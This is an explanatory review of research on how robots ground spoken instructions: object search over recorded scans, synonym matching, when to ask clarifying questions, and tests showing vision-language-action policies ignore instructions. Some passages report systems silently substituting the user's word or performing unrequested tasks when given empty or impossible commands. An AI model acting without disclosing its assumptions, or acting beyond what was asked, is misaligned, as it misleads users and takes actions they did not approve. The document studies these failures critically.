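A robot that builds its map before it hears the instruction may leave out a detail the instruction depends on. For example, a map that lists three "plush toys" will not help if the user wants the one with a bow tie. *FEIJOA* (Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that instead goes back to the recorded images for each instruction.

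The agent starts with a scan of the room, made of colour pictures with distance measurements. For "put the plush toy closest to the chair into the bin", its language model searches for "plush toy", "chair" and "bin". The search software looks for each of these in every picture, combines repeated views of the same object, and returns a list of possible matches, called object hypotheses, each with a position, a size and pictures that show it. The agent then compares the toys' distances to the chair. If nothing fits, it searches again with different words.

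The researchers tested this on 103 descriptions, such as "least ergonomic keyboard" and "soda cans not in a container", across four scenes. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right object and no wrong ones.

| Method | Exactly right | Time per description |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that compares hypotheses | 94.2% | 29.5 s |
| Search software without the agent | 47.6% | 2.4 s |
| Best map built in advance | 68.0% | 8.5 s |
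| Gemini 3.8 Flash, given every picture | 96.1% | 16.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, given every picture | 93.2% | 17.3 s |

The comparison with the search software shows how much the agent gains by checking what the software returns. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model inside the agent, did slightly better than the agent when it looked at all the pictures itself. The agent was better only at finding complete sets of objects, such as all the plush toys. The agent also returns each object's size and the views that show it, which the robot needs to plan its movements. It does not have to fit the whole scan into a single request.

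These scores are far above those on Ref-Adv, but the two tests used different models and pictures. The scores still show that leading models can now find objects from descriptions that INGRESS could not have handled.

Agarwal and colleagues then gave 50 tasks to Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In half of them, the user did not name every object directly. Spot completed 35 tasks. Of the 15 failures, 13 were physical, such as failed grasps, and only two came from choosing the wrong object or from the agent's reasoning.

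Some of the agent's choices still depended on what the robot could reach. In one test, the robot had to fetch a teddy bear. The scan contained three, but two were out of reach, so the agent chose the third, which was reasonable because any bear would do. But if the user wanted mug A and a chair blocked the way to it, the same approach would bring them mug B. The agent should use its ability to ask a person for help in that case.

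A second model checks the robot's work by comparing pictures from before and after an action. The researchers replayed 20 steps in which the robot had failed to place or wipe something properly. The agent overlooked 9 of the failures when it saw only the robot's status messages, 6 when it also saw the pictures, and 2 when it received the second model's result. For a placement, the second model checks whether the object the robot was holding has reached its destination, so it would pass either mug A or mug B beside the kettle. The pictures attached to each hypothesis would help the user more, because she could see both mugs and tap the one she meant.

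### When the user's word is not the system's word

Smaller models are cheaper to run, but some depend heavily on particular words. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. They reworded 226 instructions in 29 ways, such as changing "put a book in sidetable" to "put a novel in the end table". Success rates fell by 21 to 52 per cent of their original values.

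Changing the names of objects caused most of the drop in success. One agent with seven billion parameters, trained by trial and error on ALFWorld's standard instructions, succeeded 89.2 per cent of the time when the object names stayed the same and 12.1 per cent when synonyms replaced them. Similar agents could match almost 80 per cent of the synonyms correctly when shown the full list of ALFWorld's labels, but during a task they often came across the right object and left it where it was.

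The researchers suggest that the agents struggled because they could see only part of the house. An agent that has been asked for a novel and finds a "book" has to decide whether this is the novel or whether something labelled "novel" is still in a drawer. The researchers' remedy, BINDIntent, measures how close in meaning the user's word is to each label the agent has seen. It then estimates the probability p that a newly discovered object would not be a closer match. With k places still unexplored, the probability that the current best match will remain the best is

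$$P=p^{k}$$

If p is 0.95 for "book", P is 36 per cent with 20 drawers and cupboards unopened and 90 per cent with two. As P rises, BINDIntent becomes more likely to replace "novel" with "book" in the instruction. This method raised the seven-billion-parameter agent's success with synonyms from 12.1 to 57.6 per cent. Replacing the word with the closest label immediately was less effective, and it cut the agent's success from 89.2 to 62.5 per cent when the user's words were already correct.

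BINDIntent makes the replacement without telling the user. SHRDLU printed its assumption when it decided what the word "it" meant, and an agent could similarly say here, "I'm taking the book on the desk to be your novel." The user could then correct the agent before it put the wrong book away.

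## From 2022: deciding when to ask

In 2022, robotics researchers began using large language models as planners. The model reads an instruction and a list of the objects in view, then writes the robot's next steps in ordinary words. INGRESS had asked a question whenever several objects matched the user's description, but a language model has no such rule. It can write a plan for one reading of an ambiguous instruction as fluently as for a clear instruction.

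*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model picks the metal bowl, the robot could damage the microwave or start a fire, and the user would not be able to tell from the plan's wording that the model had guessed.

### Models that answer anyway

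People often leave out information a robot needs when they ask it a question. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, showed 50 non-experts videos of indoor scenes and asked them to write questions for a robot in those scenes. Of the 500 questions, 32.4 per cent lacked necessary information. They then tested vision-language models on 1,636 questions that annotators had deliberately made unanswerable, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" when several white cabinets were visible. A correct response declined to answer and gave the reason.

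| | Declined, all unanswerable questions | Declined, several objects fit the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% | 4.4% |
| People | 91.2% | 88.6% |

Gemini declined to answer 86 per cent of the questions whose answers were not in the video, such as the floor area of a bedroom. It did far worse when several objects matched the question, perhaps because each one, such as each of several cabinets, gives a plausible answer. In the kitchen example, the same error would lead the agent to bring the user mug B.

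These models are from 2025, and newer ones may decline more often, but extra reasoning does not reliably help. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set its reasoning effort above "low". They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

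### KnowNo: a cut-off learned from past cases

Ren and colleagues' method, KnowNo, turns each planning step into a multiple-choice question. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The probability the model then gives each letter as its answer becomes that option's score. KnowNo scores letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

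A score of 0.6 does not mean that an option is right 60 per cent of the time, since language models can be overconfident. KnowNo therefore uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off from cases in which people have already marked the right option. For each of these N calibration cases, it calculates

$$\kappa_i = 1-\text{score of the right option in case } i$$

A high κ means that the model gave the right option a low score. The user chooses ε, the share of failures she will accept, and the software sets

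$$\hat q=\text{the }\frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil}{N}\text{ quantile of }\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_N$$

It sorts the values of κ from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as q̂. For a new instruction, it keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks for help.

Suppose the kitchen robot has 19 calibration cases, and the software ranks the scores of the right options from highest to lowest. The 16th score is 0.4 and the 18th is 0.3. If the user accepts one failure in ten, the software uses the score at position 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q̂ is 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.3. If she accepts one in five, it uses the score at position 20 × 0.8 = 16, so q̂ is 0.6 and the cut-off is 0.4. The table applies both cut-offs to the mug probabilities calculated earlier for "the red mug".

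| | Mug A (0.5625) | Mug B (0.375) | Blue mug (0.0625) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 0.3 | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Asks which red mug |
| Cut-off 0.4 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Takes mug A |

The robot's scores are the same in both rows, but it asks before acting when the user tolerates fewer mistakes and acts without asking when the user tolerates more.

### What the guarantee covers

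Conformal prediction guarantees that the options it keeps will include the right one with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the quality of the language model. If the new instruction is like the 19 old ones, its κ is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 values. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case the right option passes the cut-off of 0.3.

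The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Ren and colleagues make the stronger assumption that each case is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the user calibrated the robot when she owned one red mug and has since bought another, the old cases don't represent her kitchen anymore, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The right option must also be on the list. Option E covers actions the model did not generate, since the user can then supply the right one. It helps less when an object is hidden from the camera. If mug A is behind a saucepan, mug B's probability rises to 86 per cent, as calculated earlier, and the robot takes it without asking under either cut-off. Ren and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that the text given to the model must describe the objects correctly and the robot must be able to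 carry out the chosen action. They also assume that the user always answers correctly.

Even when all of this holds, the guarantee applies to instructions as a whole, not to each kind of instruction. If ten instructions in every hundred involve the two red mugs, a robot could get all ten wrong and everything else right and still meet a target of 90 per cent. A user who cares most about those ten would have to calibrate separately on similar cases.

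A small calibration set could also, by chance, produce a cut-off that misses the target. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and tightened the cut-off so that they could be 99 per cent confident of meeting the target with that particular set. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. For multi-step tasks, they calibrated on whole sequences, using the lowest score that the right option received at any step.

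KnowNo was tested on a robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85 per cent. The comparison method added options from the highest score down until their combined score passed a threshold, which was tuned so that the method's plans were as good as KnowNo's.

| | KnowNo | Adding up scores | Never asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right plan | 87% | 87% | 62% |
| Task completed | 76% | 75% | 51% |
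| Asked for help | 67% | 81% | 0% |

The plans met the target, but the completed tasks did not, because the robot also made physical mistakes that the guarantee does not cover. KnowNo asked less often than the other method but still needed help in two-thirds of trials. In a food-sorting task with several steps, it asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so it should ask fewer questions in ordinary use. The plans still met the target when the language model was replaced with GPT-3.5, whose scores were biased towards options D and E, but the rate of asking rose to 86 per cent, so a poor model means that the user has to answer more questions.

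### What a question is worth

KnowNo applies the same failure rate to every instruction, whether the robot is going to move a mug or throw it away. Decision theorists can account for this difference with the value of information, which is how much an answer would improve the expected result of acting.

Suppose the right mug is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. If the robot takes mug A now, it expects 0.5625. A decisive question, such as "The one by the sink, the one on the shelf or the blue one?", would let it choose correctly every time, for a value of 1. The question gains 0.4375. If a wrong choice instead costs 1, acting now is worth 0.5625 − 0.4375 = 0.125, and the question gains 0.875. In general, if p is the probability of the best candidate and L is the loss from a wrong choice,

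$$\text{gain}=(1-p)(1+L)$$

The robot should ask if the gain is larger than the burden that the question puts on the user.

| What a mistake leads to | L | Acting now | Gain from a decisive question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user fetches the right mug herself | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| She must also wash the wrong mug and put it back | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| The robot has thrown away the wrong mug | 9 | −3.375 | 4.375 |

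If the user is standing at the counter, the penalty for asking might be 0.1, and the robot should ask in all three cases. If she is on the telephone and the penalty is 0.6, it should take mug A in the first case and ask in the other two. The stakes can matter more than the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is 95 per cent sure which mug to throw away gains 0.5 from asking, more than the 0.4375 it gains when it is only 56 per cent sure which mug to move.

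A question is less valuable when its answer resolves less uncertainty. When L is 0, asking "Do you mean the one by the sink?" gains 0.375. If the user says no, the robot will take mug B, which is wrong only if she wanted the blue one.

Sometimes the robot can learn as much by acting as by asking. Suppose the user is watching and can say, "No, the other red one." A question carries a penalty of 0.1 every time, for a net value of 0.9. If a correction carries the same penalty and always leads to the right mug, the robot needs one only 43.75 per cent of the time, so starting with mug A is worth about 0.96. Starting is better as long as the penalty for a correction is less than about 2.3 times the penalty for a question. Legible motion would help keep the penalty for a correction small. None of this applies when the mistake can't be corrected, for example because the mug is already in the rubbish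 lorry.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant, REVOIR, that makes these comparisons in words. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It simulates the user's answer to each possible question, estimates how much better the resulting action would be, and subtracts a penalty for the effort of reading and answering. In one test, the assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

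In another test, the assistant answered ambiguous factual questions, and the researchers varied whether the simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With the smallest language model they tried, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible, while the other methods asked as many questions as they did without corrections.

### Detecting ambiguity in the camera image

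All of these calculations start from a list of candidates. Some newer systems instead judge from the camera image whether an instruction is ambiguous.

In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model, AmbResVLM, to list the objects in a request, say whether the request is ambiguous, write a question and interpret the reply. In *CLUE*, Abrini and Chetouani (2026) looked for signs of ambiguity in a model's attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives each part of an image as it processes the words. For a picture of two apples, the map had a bright spot on each apple when the instruction was "detect the apple", but only one bright spot when it was "detect the red apple".

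Abrini and Chetouani trained a small network to judge from such maps whether an instruction was ambiguous. They tested it on 100 real photographs, each with one ambiguous and one clear instruction. It flagged 87 per cent of the ambiguous instructions, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 41 per cent of the clear ones. A robot could show the map to its user, who might understand two bright spots on two mugs without explanation, though the researchers did not test this with users.

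They also trained a version that answers yes or no in text, and compared it with AmbResVLM on Chisari's photographs of an office and a kitchen. In the table, precision is the share of flagged instructions that were ambiguous, recall is the share of ambiguous instructions that the system flagged, and F1 combines the two. The last row is a calculation for a set with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous instructions, like the one Chisari's group built.

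| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, given a correct list of objects | 47% | 81% | 0.60 |
| AmbResVLM | 48% | 78% | 0.59 |
| Abrini and Chetouani's yes-or-no version | 90% | 64% | 0.75 |
| A robot that always asks | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

By this measure, KnowNo and AmbResVLM did worse than a robot that asks about everything. The yes-or-no version rarely asked unnecessary questions, but it missed more than a third of the ambiguous instructions. That balance may suit a robot that moves mugs but not one that throws them away. This version also lacks the readable map, because training it to answer in text made its attention hard to interpret.

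In AmbResVLM's most striking result, a real robot's success rate rose from 69.6 to 97.1 per cent across three tasks. Most of the gain came from trials in which the user wanted a different object from the one in the robot's demonstrations, such as a yellow cup instead of a blue one. The older method kept choosing the familiar cup and could not use the user's description to pick a different one. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of finding the object the user describes more than the benefit of asking about it.

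### Training a model to ask

Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train models to decide when to ask. A model tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, but the difficulty is deciding what to reward.

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning*, set a simulated robot a task called Ask-to-Act. The robot might have to bring "the cup" in a home with several cups, so it must find the cups and work out which one is meant. It can ask about an object's appearance, size or location, and a language model that knows the right object answers yes or no. When the researchers rewarded the robot only for finishing the task, it never succeeded. They then used another language model, which had full knowledge of the scene, to identify questions that would narrow the choice,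 and also rewarded the robot for each of those it asked.

| | Success in new homes | Success on harder tasks | Questions asked for each one needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 and 2.5 |
| Trained on worked examples | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 and 0.8 |
| GPT-4o, using the robot's camera | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 and 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, given a full list of objects and examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 and 1.9 |

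The harder tasks required more questions than the training tasks, for instance because there were four similar objects instead of two. GPT-4o did well once it had the full list (last row), which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in exploring and keeping track of the home. The robot trained by reinforcement learning asked more than twice as many questions as it needed. Ramrakhya and colleagues found that it succeeded more often when they allowed it more questions, so a user who wants fewer interruptions has to accept more failures.

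Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for how much its answer tells the model about the user's goal:

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\big[\log P(G\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G\mid x)\big]$$

G is a written statement of what the user really wants, L is its length in tokens (words or parts of words), x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and the answer. Suppose the user wants mug B. Without the division by length, an answer that raises mug B's probability from 0.375 to 1 scores 0.98, while one that only rules out the blue mug raises it to 0.4 and scores 0.06.

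The researchers had the simulated user give details only when a question was specific and relevant. If it had revealed everything in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the model would have earned a high reward for a vague question. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of five customer-service agents. The average success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with about one question per task. That is roughly two more successes per agent on the 115 retail tasks and three more on the 50 airline tasks. Allowing more questions helped up to a point and then reduced success, perhaps because the longer conversation distracted the agent.

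An answer can also be informative without being useful. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about her but would not help the agent choose, whereas asking when she must arrive could. The method runs the agent several times with a given question and several times without it, all from the same point in a conversation, and treats the difference in success as the question's value. It repeats the measurement during training because this value falls as the agent gets better at guessing and rises as it gets better at using answers.

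CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of its test settings. On a travel task it scored 63.7 per cent, against 50.5 for the next best method. When the researchers chose which questions to practise by information gain instead of value, the results were worse than with unguided practice in two of six settings.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate the reward for asking at the right time from the reward for asking a good question. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request and gets nothing extra for answering one directly. A second reward depends on how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the right answer. The table shows how often different versions of a seven-billion-parameter model asked for clarification when given questions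 about financial tables.

| | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer | 0% | 0% |
| Told to ask first | 100% | 100% |
| Told to decide for itself | 33% | 41% |
| Trained with both rewards | 87% | 26% |

When left to decide whether to ask for clarification, the untrained model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. Training reversed this, but most of the model's clarifying questions could still be unnecessary. About 16 per cent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. In every 100 requests, the trained model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones.

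### Looking before asking

The trained models above learn when to interrupt the user, but a robot can often get the information it needs by moving its camera. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) mounts a camera on a robot arm and lets a vision-language model choose at each step whether to look from another angle, ask the user or pick an object. The paper compares this with three methods that kept the camera still until they had chosen an object. One picked immediately, one asked about its top candidate, and one asked the user to choose from a list. Each method had one attempt at each of nine scenes.

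| | Right object | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| Looks, then asks if necessary | 9 of 9 | 3 |
| Asks about one candidate at a time | 7 of 9 | 9 |
| Asks the user to choose from a list | 7 of 9 | 8 |
| Picks immediately | 2 of 9 | 0 |

In five scenes, the robot needed a detail it could not yet see, such as a letter on top of a box. The methods that asked the user also solved all five, because she knew which object she wanted, but each needed a question to do it. In two other scenes, only the robot that looked around found the requested medicine. It was outside the camera's view, so asking the user to choose between the visible boxes could not have helped.

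Moving closer also improved the robot's questions. When the user had not said which medicine she wanted, the robot with the fixed camera asked whether she meant "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". The robot that had moved closer could read out the names on the boxes, and she replied that she wanted something for her stomach. A person who cannot see the table from the robot's side could answer a question that names the medicines more easily than one that describes where they are and how they look.

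Nine scenes are too few to estimate success rates. Looking can also take a lot of work, as when the robot needed 16 new views to find the volume number on a book. One of its three questions was unnecessary. The user had already named a medicine, but the robot offered her two others and searched further only when she repeated the name.

### Users who always know the answer

Most of these results come from simulated users. In Ask-to-Act, the language model playing the user knows the exact object and answers every question with a yes or no. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it knows the true intention. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give noisy, incomplete or ambiguous answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether their method works with real users.

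Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulation more closely than most. People agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and REVOIR still did well with an "inattentive" simulated user. The researchers too say the next step is to test with real people.

Real users often give answers that do not fit the question. In one of Liu and Yang's scenes, the robot with the fixed camera asked about the object with the colourful pattern, and the user replied with the name of the medicine. The robot could not use the name, so it repeated its question word for word until she said yes. Other users may not know which side the robot means by "left", or may say yes without looking, perhaps more often as the robot asks more questions.

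Such mistakes make a question less valuable. Suppose the user's answers are right 90 per cent of the time and the robot acts on them. With L at 0, the gain from asking about the mugs falls from 0.4375 to 0.3375, so a question is still worthwhile if the penalty for asking her is 0.1. If she says yes to everything, asking "Do you mean the one by the sink?" gains nothing, and the robot may treat its guess about mug A as confirmed.

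The effect is greatest when a mistake is permanent. If the robot is throwing a mug away and L is 9, following an answer that is right 90 per cent of the time has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the robot would do just as well to leave the mugs where they are. A single question, even a well-chosen one, does not justify throwing a mug away, so the robot should also show her the mug before dropping it in the bin.

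## From 2023: robot policies that take words directly, and tests of whether the words decide the action

A clarification question helps only if the robot acts on the answer. INGRESS and KnowNo selected an object or a next step before the arm moved, so the user's answer could change that choice. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), in which one network turns camera images and words directly into movements. When researchers changed the instruction but not the scene, some of these robots kept reaching for the same object.

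### How a VLA turns words into movement

In 2023, RT-2 transferred knowledge from a vision-language model trained on web data to a robot's movements, as Jiang and colleagues recount. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) describes two later vision-language-action models (VLAs), π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which appear in most of the experiments below. In each, a vision-language model called the backbone processes the images and the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movements. In π0.5, the backbone has about 3 billion parameters and the decoder has 300 million.

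The decoder learns through flow matching. For each training example, the software blends a demonstrated movement x<sub>1</sub> with a random one x<sub>0</sub>:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

The decoder receives this blend, the value of t (between 0 and 1) and the backbone's output, and learns to predict x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>0</sub>. If the demonstration moves the hand 8 centimetres left and the random movement goes 2 centimetres right, the correct prediction is 10 centimetres left. On the robot, the decoder starts from a random movement and corrects it in a few steps to produce a short series of hand movements. After these movements, the network receives new images and repeats the process.

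The demonstrations come from people who steer a robot through tasks. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, point out that one recording can contain hundreds or thousands of images but usually has a single instruction. If every recording from the user's kitchen shows the robot fetching mug A, the network can predict the movement from the images alone and gains nothing by learning what "the red mug" refers to.

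A VLA also gives the user less to inspect than earlier systems. The forklift model had a score for each phrase, and INGRESS could describe the object it had chosen. Wulff and Cangelosi note that π0.5 and GR00T have no separate component for grounding. The backbone passes the decoder long lists of numbers with no labels such as "mug A", so the user can't tell which mug the arm will take until it starts to move.

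### Naming a different object in the same scene

The instruction-swap test keeps the scene fixed and changes the object named in the instruction. If the words decide the action, the robot should reach for the new object. In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported such a test on LIBERO-Object, part of a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Each scene contains several groceries and a basket, and each scene was always paired with the same target during training. For example, they changed "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The new target was always visible and within reach, and the training data included it.

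They tested π0.5, GR00T and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. They then repeated the test with real robots in six scenes.

| | Reached for the object now named | Completed the task with it | Reached for the original object | Completed the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
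| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Each scene held six objects, so a robot that chose at random would have reached for the named one about 17 per cent of the time. Every model did worse. They handled the wrong object skilfully, so poor motor control does not explain the result.

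Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the instructions to test whether the words had any effect. In one condition they replaced nouns with random ones, and in another they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, from templates that could produce "Find the shiny volcano and bring it to the sandwich". They still counted a trial as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

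| | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 98.5% | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Goal | 97.5% | 75.2% | 4.0% |

The random sentences lowered success everywhere, so the words affect the movements. But on LIBERO-Object, both models still put the usual grocery in the basket in more than half of the trials. The random-noun results for LIBERO-Object are less informative than they look, because some instructions probably kept the name of their target. The researchers' list of replaceable words includes "basket", "butter" and "sauce" but not "milk", "ketchup" or "soup".

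A user can run the swap test without any technical knowledge. She leaves both red mugs where they are, asks for the one by the sink, has the robot put it back, and then asks for the one on the shelf. If the robot goes to the sink both times, it is not using the words that tell it where the mug is.

### Scenes that give the task away

The four parts of LIBERO differ in how much a picture reveals about the task. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one kitchen scene, whereas in the other three parts each scene usually has one task. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this difference to test what a policy, the program that chooses a robot's actions, can do without language. It compared policies trained on images alone with policies trained on images and instructions, both on LIBERO and on 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark.

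| | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

A high score on the first four rows is therefore poor evidence that a robot understands instructions. On LIBERO-Goal, the image-only policy completed the right task only about one time in ten, which is the rate it would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

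Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

Here ℓ is the instruction, a is the action and v is the camera view. The left side measures how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the view reveals, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction is given the view. If each scene has one task, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. If ten tasks are equally common in the scene, the right side is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the instruction can help predict the action. When the left side is zero, a network may still use the words, but using them cannot help it predict the demonstrated actions.

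Robots can pass the swap test on LIBERO-Goal. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen. The two versions completed the newly named task in 92 and 96 per cent of trials, as often as they completed the original tasks. The same kind of model had followed the new instruction about 1 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Object. The design of a VLA therefore does not prevent instructions from determining which task the robot does. But both versions had trained on all ten instructions in that kitchen, so the test required them to distinguish familiar instructions, not interpret a new one.

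Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns other feasible tasks, some with objects that had only been part of the background and some with objects the robot had never handled in training. They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the robot finished the task. π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8 per cent of trials and finished the task in 13.2 per cent, but it finished the scene's training task in 60.9 per cent. On the part most like Jiang and colleagues' test, it touched the named object in 11.4 per cent of trials, close to their 13.0 per cent.

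Fang and colleagues then removed the old target from some of the scenes and gave the same requests. Averaged over three VLAs, contact with the named object rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent, and task completion rose from 20 to 40 per cent. The robots could often find and handle the new object, but the familiar one had drawn them away from it. In the kitchen, a robot asked for mug B might be more likely to fetch it if mug A were put away in a cupboard.

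### How to do it, and when to do nothing

A user may also want to tell the robot how to do a task, for instance to pick the mug up by its handle. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* tests whether robot policies follow such instructions, using episodes in which a simulated arm had failed. A vision-language model watched each failure and wrote a correction, such as an instruction to grasp lower. The researchers then reran the episode with the correction, with the opposite advice, or with no correction but a different random starting point for the decoder.

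For three general VLAs, the proper correction rescued 12.8 per cent of 390 failed episodes, the reversed correction rescued 11.8 per cent, and trying again without a correction rescued 28.2 per cent. The retry had an advantage, because the corrected runs kept the random start that had already led to failure. Both kinds of correction shared that start, so the gap between them should have been larger if the robots had been using the content of the corrections.

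Given these results, a user who sees the arm go wrong with one of these VLAs might do better to stop the robot and start again than to correct it by saying "further left".

Jang and colleagues tested whether a robot stays still when it has no instruction. They gave six trained models an empty instruction in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, 200 times each. All six started moving every time, and five completed one of the kitchen's tasks, such as putting the bowl on the plate, in 30.5 to 94 per cent of trials. The two GR00T models also acted when given requests they could not carry out, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", completing some other task in 61 and 73 per cent of trials. Every demonstration the models had learned from showed a robot doing something, so they had no examples of waiting.

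The researchers tried three ways to keep the robots still. The first, adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, never kept a robot still and made three of the six models complete more unwanted tasks.

The second method compares the robot's first planned movements with those it would plan for an empty instruction. If the two differ by no more than the model's usual random variation, the robot holds still. This worked for five models, wrongly blocking at most 5 per cent of real requests. For π0.5, it blocked 22 per cent of real requests and let through a third of the nonsense inputs. The comparison can show only that the words changed the plan, not whether they changed it correctly.

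The third method was to train GR00T to hold still when an instruction was empty or meaningless. The retrained models no longer completed tasks when given such instructions, although the arm often drifted. But when an instruction named an object that was not in the kitchen, they completed an unrequested task in 66 to 70 per cent of trials. If mug A were in the dishwasher, a robot like this might put the bowl on the plate instead.

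### Three explanations

Researchers disagree about why the words have so little effect on the robot's actions. Lian and colleagues argue that the network learns to ignore them. The success of image-only policies shows that the actions in training data can often be predicted without the words. But those policies never received any words, so their success doesn't establish whether a network trained with words ignores them.

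Fang and colleagues tested that more directly by removing the instruction from trained VLAs. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1 to 69.1 per cent for one model, from 96.9 to 51.7 for π0.5, and from 94.2 to 18.5 for an older model, π0. So models that score nearly the same with instructions can depend on them to very different degrees.

Lin and colleagues kept the words the same and changed the picture. They trained a VLA on short movements such as "lower the object" and measured how often the robot moved in the stated direction. It did so 98 per cent of the time with the matching picture, 63 per cent with no picture, and 35 per cent with a picture from the opposite movement. Random choice would give 50 per cent, so the opposite picture often reversed the robot's direction rather than just distracting it.

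Jiang and colleagues propose a second explanation, that the network encodes the words but the words do not control the action. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula for predicting one fact from a network's internal numbers. The probe identified the requested object from the numbers for the instruction with nearly perfect accuracy, even though the robot usually took a different object.

A probe like this shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Its presence is unsurprising here, because the researchers took the numbers from the positions of the instruction's own words. A network could keep a record of the word "milk" there without connecting it to the carton in the picture. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that their results do not establish the cause of the failure.

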